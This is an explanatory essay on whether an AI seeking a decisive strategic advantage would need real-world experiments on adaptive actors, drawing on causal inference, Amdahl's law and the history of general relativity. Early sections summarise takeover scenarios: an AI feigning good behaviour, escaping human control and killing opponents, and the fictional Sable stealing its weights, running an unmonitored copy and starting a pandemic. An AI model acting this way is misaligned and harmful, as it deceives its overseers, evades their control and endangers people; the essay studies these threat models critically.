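# Real-world experimentation by AI systems and the multi-agent setting of AI risk

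## The argument and the terms it uses

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away humanity's control of the future. In much of the theory, one very capable system makes a plan and carries it out with little interference from the rest of the world. Several of the objections critics have raised to this picture fit together into one argument. To act decisively, a system would need facts that nobody has recorded, so it would have to run experiments. Many of these would be on people, firms, states and other AI systems, whose reactions would all affect the outcome.

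### One agent with one plan

A *single optimiser* is one AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that picks its actions to bring about one set of goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the single-optimiser picture its best-known form. Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky has argued for it since the 2000s, most recently with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

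The picture starts from a jump in ability. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates Bostrom's case as a series of propositions before attacking it, and a simple growth law stands near the centre:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of the system, O is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Because a system that can work on itself adds to O, Benthall writes O = αI + β, where αI is the system's contribution and β is that of outside engineers. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the "intelligence explosion" described in the literature. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*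 (Luuk, 2026) quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky for canonical statements of the view under attack.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why the two expect an AI's goals to diverge from those of its makers. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success produces a system that pursues something, though not necessarily what the engineers intended. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that certain intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, more resources and greater intelligence, help with almost any final goal, so even an agent with a very odd final goal and no malice would have reason to compete with humans for the means to achieve it.

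The plan in *Superintelligence* has four stages, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group on the book. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The seed AI then becomes the main source of its own improvements and acquires any strategic skills it lacked. Next, it prepares covertly, feigning good behaviour and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, and might begin by killing the humans who could oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story about a fictional system named Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

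### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Such a plan aims at a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead in power, technological or otherwise, that is large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's wording and then gives a stricter definition, under which an agent has the advantage when it holds effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The entry also notes that dominating a civilisation can be much harder than destroying it. The argument from experiment mainly concerns an agent that gains control and keeps it.

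Historical cases help illustrate the idea, though people dispute them. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post for the same reading group, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred men each. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of their success. Another exchange concerned an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become some 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano said that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of world output. He still agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

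A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A singleton can be good or bad, and it can contain many independent people who pursue their own ends. A single optimiser is therefore not the same thing as a singleton, because it is a kind of agent rather than a world order and may hold no power at all.

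In the catastrophic story, a decisive strategic advantage produces a singleton. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep everyone else from catching up, and that a singleton is a plausible outcome of many such scenarios. His 2014 book goes further, claiming that the leader could "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects" (quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, 2022). Bostrom also holds that the considerations that might stop a human organisation from seizing power in this way would restrain an AI less. The 2022 paper objects that a superintelligent power might never gain a large enough lead. Both terms remain in use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, discusses a decisive strategic advantage as a means of forcibly stopping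 every other AI programme.

### Experiments and adaptive actors

Whether an agent could get that far depends partly on what it could find out and how. *Existing data* is every record that an AI could already read, including the results of other people's experiments. An *experiment* is an action that someone takes at least partly to find out what follows from it. Many experiments also serve another purpose. For example, a firm that sends out an offer to see who replies is running an experiment, even if it also hopes to make sales.

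Suppose a café owner wonders whether raising the price of coffee would drive customers away. She can observe, by counting the cups she sells at today's price or by watching a nearby café that has just raised its own. She can simulate, by entering a guess about her customers into a spreadsheet that predicts sales. Or she can experiment, by raising her price for two weeks and counting again. If she only watches the other café and its sales fall, the cause could be the higher price or a week of rain. Luuk likewise argues that passive observation in science leaves many hypotheses ambiguous, and that researchers have to set up specific conditions, often with special apparatus, to tell them apart.

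Luuk defines a system's "accessible knowledge base" as the relevant propositions that the system can reach without measuring, experimenting or widening its own permissions. A password-protected file falls outside this base until the system breaks in, which Luuk treats as a gain in control. "Existing data" as defined above is a little wider. It includes stolen files because they record something that somebody already knew. Reading a stolen file is not an experiment, although trying out ways to steal it may well be.

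An *adaptive actor* is a person, organisation, state or AI system that changes its behaviour in response to what others do. The rival café across the road is an adaptive actor. If the owner raises her price, the rival may keep his price the same to win her customers or may raise it too, so her fortnight's figures reflect his decision as well as her customers' tastes. Her oven is a passive system, which at a given setting bakes much the same from day to day.

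Once the rival can respond, the two cafés are in a *multi-agent setting*, where the outcome depends on the choices of several actors that respond to one another. A *complex system* has many interacting parts, and nobody can work out its overall behaviour by studying each part separately. In road traffic, for example, ordinary braking can cause a jam that no driver intended. *Deployment* is the use of an AI system by people and firms outside its developer, which brings the system into contact with many adaptive actors.

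### The five steps

With these terms, the *argument from experiment* runs as follows.

1. Decisive action needs facts that existing data do not settle.
2. Reasoning and simulation cannot supply these facts, so the AI has to run experiments.
3. Many of the missing facts concern adaptive actors.
4. Experiments on adaptive actors take time, and others can notice them, so others can respond.
5. The outcome therefore depends on many actors, and models of AI risk that assume a single optimiser mislead.

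The argument is reconstructed from claims that several writers make separately and for different purposes, and some of those writers might not accept all of it.

Luuk argues most strongly for the first two steps. In Luuk's account, a superintelligent system would start with the same limits of knowledge as its contemporaries, and in physical domains it could extend them only as fast as experiments allow. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) records a similar argument from sceptics, that pure intelligence brings diminishing returns and that what counts is the ability to conduct experiments in physical reality. Benthall reaches a similar conclusion through statistics. A system that predicts by Bayesian inference, revising the probability of each hypothesis as data come in, can calculate more accurately or faster, but both improvements have a limit.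 It has no intelligent way to rewrite its own starting assumptions. To improve further it needs better data, which it can get only by interacting with the thing it studies. "Interact" is a broader term than "experiment" and could include mere observation, so Benthall supports step 2 only in part.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) supports the same step with a different argument. When many variables interact in an open environment, the possible outcomes multiply until no physically possible computer could map and evaluate them all. Heylighen uses this to argue that nobody can write down a complete measure of value for an AI to maximise. Applied to planning, the argument suggests that an AI could not simulate the world in full, though it may not need a full simulation to plan. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability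 to design and run experiments?*, that AIs must sometimes wait for results, but they think this constraint is much weaker than it looks.

Reed (2026) clearly argues for step 3 in the essay *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed also argues for steps 1 and 2, and holds that much of the missing data comes only from dealing with actors in a market.

None of these writers states step 4 outright. Luuk covers the part about time, though more for physical tests than for tests on people. Kraus comes closest to stating the part about notice. Kraus finds it unrealistic that, in the story of Sable, intelligence agencies detect advanced cyberattacks but blame human hackers every time, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an autonomous AI. Kraus instead expects visible disruptions on the way to superintelligence, which could alarm the public and prompt governments to act. Kraus also argues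 for step 5, saying that an AI bent on taking over would face billions of humans and perhaps billions of highly competent AI agents, many of which might want to prevent any single agent from winning.

The argument depends on some steps more than others, and most of all on step 1. If the facts that decisive action requires are already on record, the AI has no need to experiment and steps 2 to 4 no longer apply. Step 2 can fail for some kinds of fact without much harm to the rest of the argument. If careful reasoning could settle every open question in chemistry but could not predict how a government would respond to an ultimatum, facts of the second kind would be enough for the argument to succeed. If step 3 fails, a weaker argument survives, close to the one Luuk actually makes, in which physical tests slow the AI down and give others time, but the thing being tested does not react to the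 test.

Step 4 depends on experiments being both slow and noticeable. If an experiment ends within seconds, there is no time to respond even if everyone notices it, and a slow experiment prompts no deliberate countermeasure if nobody notices it. Luuk lists objections to one condition or the other. In purely digital domains, trial and error can run at the speed of computers, and automated laboratories may shorten the cycle elsewhere.

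Step 5 could hold even if steps 1 to 4 were all false. Several AI systems of similar strength might exist at the same time for reasons unrelated to experiments, and the outcome would then depend on many actors. Steps 1 to 4 also don't guarantee step 5, because others might have every opportunity to respond and fail to use it. The single optimiser would then still win, but later than Bostrom and Yudkowsky supposed.

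## What existing data can settle and what only an experiment can

Step 1 of the argument from experiment is that decisive action needs facts that existing data do not settle. One reason to doubt this is that people learn far less from their data than the data contain, so a much better reasoner might learn from existing data most of what human scientists run experiments to find out. The best-known version of this doubt is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

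### The falling apple

In the story, humans stand for an AI and receive messages from senders who stand for us. The humans have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one binary digit a second, and after about a month and a half they have sent a grid of 4,194,304 digits. A second grid follows ten years later. Physicists and cryptographers work out that the grids are pictures of objects moving in a five-dimensional space, and after a few grids they can predict what the next will look like. The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent. The humans persuade them to grant Internet access and trick one of them into mixing some vials, which gives the humans their first nanomachines in the senders' world.

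Yudkowsky argues that nobody, not even Einstein, has come close to using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

The claim relies on counting evidence in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so ten bits turn even odds into about 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can teach. On average, one binary digit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a repeated message adds nothing, and a digit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks the limit is very high. A hypothesis that starts at odds of one to a trillion needs only about 40 bits to reach even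 odds, and a single picture in the story has over four million digits. He takes the limit to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that would need infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, and updates on each digit.

In April 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a long reply. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a few frames would give Newton's theory a high probability and relativity a fairly good one, which is more than the story literally claims. titotal grants that the first frames rule out a vast number of possible worlds. Two or three might be enough to establish that solid objects exist, move in three dimensions and can accelerate. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, because frame 2,001 mostly repeats the 2,000 before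 it.

Many theories also fit the same frames. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pushes or pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which if anything counts against mutual attraction. The attraction exists, but titotal puts it at only about two trillionths of a newton for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple some ten billion times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to create conditions that would not arise by accident, using a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

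A Bayesian would normally use simplicity to choose between theories that fit equally well. titotal argues that simplicity does not favour relativity here, or even Newton, whose theory requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The evidence that separates the two theories, such as the eclipse test of Einstein's prediction, is not in the pictures. titotal also tricks the reader by using computer graphics for the pictures of an apple and of grass, made with software that includes neither theory of gravity.

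Several readers disputed the reply in the comments. One argued that it confused the simplicity of a law with the ease of simulating it. Einstein's equations are short in the language of curved geometry, the reader said, and a mind fluent in that language might have no reason to rank Newton's theory first. titotal conceded this for someone who already knew the physics that Einstein knew, but not for an AI with three pictures. Others pointed out that a picture contains much more than a trajectory, since shadows and colour fringes carry information about light, which could lead to relativity by another route. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

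A stronger argument is that most conceivable laws of physics would not produce apples, let alone someone to film one and show the film to an AI. An ideal reasoner could therefore favour laws that allow such things to arise, even if the film held no useful data on gravity. This method would still partly work if the film were computer-generated, because somebody had to make it. But the reasoner would have to work out which candidate laws lead to life, and nobody has shown that a physically possible machine could do so. Commenters also disagreed over how much data the inference would take. One guessed that the laws of physics fit into less than a kilobyte, while images supply megabytes. Another replied that most of the description would have to cover the link between the laws and the picture, including the fact that there is a camera on a planet of a certain size, pointed at a piece of fruit.

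The claim about three frames is probably too strong if it means that the AI would believe in relativity. If it means only that relativity would be somewhere on a long list of theories, it shows little, because an agent cannot build much on a theory it is only considering. One commenter who defended Yudkowsky's general outlook declined to defend the three frames and thought nothing important depended on them. titotal likewise notes that a real AI would have far more to go on than two pictures. So do the humans in *That Alien Message*, who read the senders' physics papers before they act and learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders did. Their success therefore depends on records of experiments as well as on inference from pictures.

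### Why more observations may not help

The film of the apple would look the same whether it was shot on the spaceship or on the planet, so a million more frames wouldn't help us tell which it was. More data of the same kind can also fail to settle questions about causes.

Suppose the café owner records each day whether she put tables on the pavement and whether the café was busy. She put tables out on half the days. The café was busy on 80% of the days with tables and on 20% of the days without. Two models explain this.

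In model A, the tables attract customers. They raise the probability of a busy day from 0.2 to 0.8.

In model B, the tables have no effect on whether a day is busy. Each day is sunny with probability 0.5, and nobody records the weather. The owner puts the tables out when it is sunny and leaves them inside when it is not. Sunshine also brings people into the street, so the probability of a busy day is 0.8 on sunny days and 0.2 on other days.

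Both models predict that 40% of entries will read "tables, busy", 10% "tables, quiet", 10% "no tables, busy" and 40% "no tables, quiet". Each entry is as probable under A as under B, so even ten million entries would provide no evidence for one model over the other. The models make different predictions only if the owner stops following the weather and decides about the tables on some other basis, such as a coin toss.

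| Probability of a busy day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tables out, as recorded in the book | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No tables, as recorded in the book | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Owner puts tables out whatever the weather | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Owner keeps tables in whatever the weather | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 under model B is the average over sunny and dull days: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2.

Now suppose that A is true and she puts the tables out every day. A busy day favours A by a factor of 0.8/0.5, which is 0.68 bits. A quiet day favours B by a factor of 0.5/0.2, or 1.32 bits. The average yield per day is

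0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Odds of 100 to 1 amount to log2(100) ≈ 6.64 bits, so starting from even odds she needs about 24 days. If B is true, each day yields about 0.32 bits and she needs about 21 days. These are averages, and an unlucky run would take longer. Someone content with odds of 4 to 1 would need about a week, but an agent planning something it can attempt only once would presumably want much better odds than 4 to 1.

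Even a superintelligent reader could not decide between the two models from the book alone, because the entries contain nothing that distinguishes them. The reader would think of both models at once, and of many others, but would still need knowledge from elsewhere.

### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and the café shows the gap between the first two. Questions of *association* ask what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a busy day is if the tables are out. Pearl writes this as P(y | x). Questions of *intervention* ask what would happen if someone acted, such as how likely a busy day would be if she put the tables out tomorrow regardless of the weather. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where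 "do" marks that somebody sets x rather than finding it so. *Counterfactual* questions ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether last Tuesday, which was quiet with the tables inside, would have been busy with them out. Being able to answer questions at one level is enough to answer those at lower levels, but not those at higher ones. Pearl's example of an intervention is doubling a price. Past sales data alone cannot predict the result, because customers may react differently to the new price than they did to earlier rises.

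*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that observing a system is almost never enough to determine the effect of every intervention on it. The paper represents a system as a structural causal model, a set of mechanisms that each determine one variable from its direct causes and random noise. Under its *causal hierarchy theorem*, almost every model has a rival that matches it on all observations but differs on the effect of some intervention. Similarly, almost every model has a rival that matches it on the effects of all interventions but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area.

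The theorem guarantees only that at least one rival model gives a different answer to at least one question. It does not show that every question about interventions is open, or that the rival is plausible given what else people know. The world is also not a random draw from all possible models.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) examines how large the gap can be. Suppose ten lights are always either all on or all off, with equal probability. One light leads and each of the others copies one other light, but nobody can see the wiring. Identifying the right wiring among the 10^9 possibilities takes about 30 bits of information, and observation supplies none of it because every wiring looks the same to an observer. Switching off a single light by hand reveals every light that depends on it, since those go dark while the rest behave as before.

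In another of Emadi's constructions, a system of 21 variables has 100 possible links. If all patterns of links are equally likely, an observer with unlimited data has at most one chance in 2^100 of getting the effects of all single interventions right. Ten different interventions are enough to determine these effects, although each might need many repetitions. Both constructions are extreme by design, and records of real systems usually contain more clues. For the argument from experiment, the number of interventions needed may matter more than the size of the gap between observation and experiment, because an agent that can act on a system might need only a few kinds of test to learn what it could not learn from any amount of observation.

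Even experiments cannot settle some questions. Emadi gives two mechanisms that respond identically to every intervention but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular past case. This limit matters more for assigning blame than for planning, since a planner mainly needs to know what its next action would do.

### What a capable agent has to know

Language models do many things well by learning patterns, which raises the question of whether an AI needs to understand causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) studied this question mathematically in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision based on what it can observe, then receives a payoff that depends on both the decision and the environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its values, and the agent knows of the change but cannot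 retrain. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

They prove that if an agent has zero regret under every such change and every random mixture of changes, one can reconstruct the full causal model of whatever affects the payoff from the agent's decisions. This holds for almost all tasks of the kind they study. The proof works by varying the mixture of changes and tracking what the agent would decide. The mixtures at which the best decision switches reveal the probabilities in the model, and the probabilities reveal which variable causes which. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions.

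Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She cannot experiment by making random decisions and watching the results. To keep judging risks well, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms, and a medical AI would need the same knowledge to match her.

The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every variable in its environment. An agent that copes with fewer may have only part of the causal model. The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment, such as diagnosis, so it does not cover a bid for power. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to active tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims that it holds "even under mediation", that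 is, when the decision works through the environment.

For step 1, the theorem implies that an agent able to carry out a long plan while conditions changed around it would need a good deal of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt note that such an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. But the proof does not require the agent to have run the experiments itself, just as the doctor learned most of what she knows from other people's experiments.

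### Causes already in the archive

The best reply to step 1 is that the theorems about observation concern records of a system that nobody has disturbed, while many existing records describe interventions. An AI can read a report of a drug trial, for example, and learn from it what effect the drug had. Similarly, if another café owner has published the result of putting her tables out at random for a month, our café owner may not need to repeat the test, provided the two cafés are similar enough.

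Accidents can also serve as experiments. Suppose the lock on the owner's storeroom once jammed while the tables were outside, and they stayed on the pavement for 24 days, whatever the weather. If the jam had nothing to do with the weather or with trade, each of those days provides the same 0.28 bits of information as a day of deliberate trial, and anyone who knows about the lock can find the answer in the existing book. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. A human researcher might find a few good ones in a career, whereas an AI could search every archive for them.

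Sometimes ordinary records are enough. Suppose the owner had noted the weather and had now and then forgotten the tables on a sunny day or put them out on a dull one. She could then use a formula that Pearl gives for the case where a recorded variable Z affects both X and Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

If model B is true, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is what the experiment would have shown. The occasional lapses are essential because, if tables and sunshine always went together, the data could not separate their effects. Emadi proves more generally that if the causal diagram is known, the sources of noise are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs, then observations determine the effect of every intervention. When there are hidden common causes, observations may leave some effects undetermined even if the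 diagram is known.

Existing knowledge can settle the most where scientists have worked out the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that in these cases one can compute the effects of an intervention directly. Astronomers know what distant stars consist of without having experimented on any, because other people worked out the relevant physics on Earth, partly by experiment, and the same physics applies to the stars.

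All these methods depend on assumptions. The owner has to assume that the weather is the only thing that affects both her tables and her trade. Pearl notes that in a case like this the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove more generally that no statistical test could verify assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions across the board. Even knowing the order of events does not remove the difficulty. The assumptions can still be reasonable. People are right to be confident that café tables do not cause sunshine, and an AI that had read widely would have many beliefs of this sort. But some of them would be wrong, and the AI might not be able to tell which from the records alone.

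An AI can also learn how to experiment by reading. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that, when allowed to intervene during the test, systems trained only on passive data could work out causal links that never appeared in their training, and language models could do something similar after seeing a few examples with explanations. An AI trained on text might therefore already be a competent experimenter, which would reduce the number of experiments it needs but not eliminate them.

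### Which facts remain open

An AI can learn some facts that are missing from existing data by observation, without an experiment. It may have no access to a record of which guard is on duty tonight or which version of a program a server runs, but an agent with a camera or a network connection could check.

Most facts that require experiments are about the effects of actions. Some of these actions have no precedent, and nobody understands their mechanisms well enough to compute the result. A chemist cannot yet calculate every side effect of a new drug the way an engineer can calculate the load on a new bridge. Bareinboim and colleagues expect mechanisms to be hardest, and perhaps impossible, to determine in complex systems that have many variables and involve humans.

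Other actions have many precedents, but the same hidden cause was present in all of them. This is common wherever people choose when to act. If governments tend to issue ultimatums when they already expect the other side to give way, the historical record will make ultimatums look more effective than they are. An AI that wanted to know what an ultimatum would achieve when the other side seemed unlikely to yield might find no past case in which a government issued one for reasons unrelated to its chances of success.

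People also measured the effects of some actions, such as doubling the price in Pearl's example, under conditions that have since changed. Those results remain informative only to the extent that the mechanisms behind them have stayed the same, which is itself a factual question. For an AI acting among many other capable AIs, the relevant data may not exist yet.

Existing data therefore do leave important questions open, as stated in Step 1, but the mathematics does not show that decisive action depends on those questions. An agent can choose among plans, and would have reason to prefer one that relied on well-understood mechanisms. Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable includes some steps that rely on such mechanisms and others that depend on open questions. Copying a file of weights to another computer is documented engineering. But existing data are unlikely to fully settle whether a new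 kind of microscopic factory would work, or what governments would do about a plague that no one could explain.

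## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

Step 2 of the argument from experiment is that reasoning and simulation cannot supply the facts that existing data leave open. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even a very capable AI would need some experiments, so much of the disagreement is about how many would still be needed and how long they would take.

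### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation has limited value if the rest runs at its old speed. The rule that now bears his name applies to any job. If a fraction p of the job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research programme takes ten years, six spent on thinking and four on experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster does the six years of thinking in about two days, but it still waits four years for results. The whole programme therefore speeds up by a factor of only about 2.5, and infinitely fast thought would hardly improve on that. If the experiments also shrink to half a year, the factor rises to about 20.

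| Thinking | Experiments | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 days | 4 years | about 4 years | about 2.5 |
| 2 days | 6 months | about 6 months | about 20 |
| 2 days | 2 weeks | about 16 days | about 225 |

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it 2.5 times faster, as before. But they think the comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because thought can also shorten the experiments. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI could do about a century of thinking in five weeks, and it could spend all of it looking for ways to cut the four years. Experiments that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, so the total time depends mostly on the longest chain of experiments in which each has to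 wait for the one before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers the same bottleneck for technology as a whole. It estimates that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow roughly 1,000-fold over that decade, then adds another factor of ten to allow for physical experiments and equipment. It predicts that AI will far exceed this higher requirement. Drug development and particle physics would lag, but mathematics, computer science and other fast fields could make up for them.

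The factor of ten is an assumption, and it implies that more thinking can always make up for waiting. In Amdahl's formula, waiting limits the overall speedup, and more thinking can't raise that limit unless it also shortens the wait. The average across fields is also of little use to an agent whose plan depends on one slow result.

### Six ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways thought can replace experiments or the time they take. One is to reinterpret old data to find an answer they already contain. This fails when several explanations fit the data equally well, as with the café tables. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention robots that learn to move purely in simulation. This works because engineers understand the mechanics of moving bodies well and often vary the simulated friction and weights so that the robot can cope with errors. A simulation cannot correct for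 a factor its makers did not know about.

An AI might also find a *faster test* that is about as reliable. This requires a quick result that reliably predicts the slow one, and someone must have checked that it does. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that, although two of these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who took a placebo.

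*Many weaker tests in parallel* can replace one strong test if their errors are independent. The café owner needed about 24 days to learn whether her tables attracted customers. She could instead ask 24 similar cafés in her town to put tables out for one day, but they would all have the same weather. If most of them are busy, either the tables work or the sun is out. Since the sun is out on half of all days, the result favours the tables by only about 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. She needs 6.64 bits, so even if the tables work she must run the test on about seven days, and adding more cafés would not help.

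The owner could avoid this problem by putting tables out at twelve cafés and keeping them in at the other twelve on the same day. The weather then affects both groups alike, so one day will usually be enough, provided the cafés do not take customers from each other. A little thought about the design saves more than three weeks, but the owner still has to run the experiment.

With *bundled tests*, an AI would change many things at once and work out the effect of each afterwards. Suppose a baker wants to know the effects of ten changes to a recipe. A standard statistical design can estimate all ten from twelve batches if the changes do not affect each other. If any two of them might interact, there are 45 more effects to estimate, and twelve results cannot determine them all, however careful the analysis. The method can still work if only a few interactions matter, but the baker would need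 some reason to believe that.

*Faster apparatus* helps when most of the delay comes from handling the experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering one organism that makes a whole list of drugs, rather than ordering the drugs separately. But better equipment will not shorten a study of what a drug does to people over ten years. The apparatus also has to exist first. titotal, who disputed the claim about the falling apple, notes that a nanofactory could speed up many experiments but would be little help to someone still trying to build the first one.

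Finally, an AI could skip the test and make a *plan that works whichever hypothesis is true*. Engineers do something similar when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites. NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, carried an atomic clock and a circuit that could correct it for relativity, which differs slightly from their description of two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. The operators left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1% of the prediction, and switched the correction on. The design allowed for both possibilities, but the operators needed a measurement to choose between them.

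Such a plan fails if the truth is not among the AI's guesses, or if different guesses require incompatible designs. The risk grows with the number of stages. If a plan has ten independent stages and the AI's guesses cover the truth at each with 90% probability, the plan works only about 35% of the time. At 99% per stage it works about 90% of the time, so a very accurate reasoner could skip tests that a slightly less accurate one would need.

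### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reinterpreting old data is general relativity. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. They think the delay held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could tell that it was right.

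The eight years do not match the history of the theory. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. In 1911 he had published an argument that gravity bends light, but he wrongly predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory, which also accounts for the curvature of space, gives about 1.7, or twice as much.

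Astronomers tried to test the earlier prediction. Rain prevented an Argentine expedition from observing the eclipse of October 1912 in Brazil. In August 1914 a German expedition travelled to Crimea for another eclipse, but war broke out and the Russians detained some of its members. Clouds blocked an American team's view near Kiev. If the sky had been clear and the measurements as good as those of 1919, the astronomers would have found about twice the bending Einstein expected. The two main results in 1919 were 1.98 and 1.61, with probable errors of 0.12 and 0.30. These are less precise than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but probably good enough to tell 1.7 from 0.83.

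An early test would therefore have revealed a mistake at a time when Einstein was very confident. In March 1914 he wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted that the whole system was correct, whether or not the eclipse observation succeeded. That system was a draft that still gave the 1911 value.

The rest of the story partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Einstein corrected the mistake without observing an eclipse, by reconsidering his equations and checking the new ones against Mercury's orbit. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain, and astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859. In 1913 Einstein and Besso had calculated that the draft theory accounted for only 18 of those 43 arcseconds. A better reasoner might have taken this more seriously and given up the draft sooner.

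Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that scientists insist on new observations mainly because people are biased and sometimes cheat. This is partly right, because a result is equally good evidence whether it arrives before or after the theory, as long as nobody has adjusted the theory to fit it. An AI could reduce the risk of such adjustment by reserving some old data for testing. The history shows that old data can replace a new experiment. It gives less support for trusting even an exceptional reasoner to judge when a test is unnecessary, because Einstein was ready to do without one when his prediction was wrong by a factor of two.

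### The Human Genome Project

The second historical example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares say finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. These figures are about right. The project ran from 1990 to April 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.
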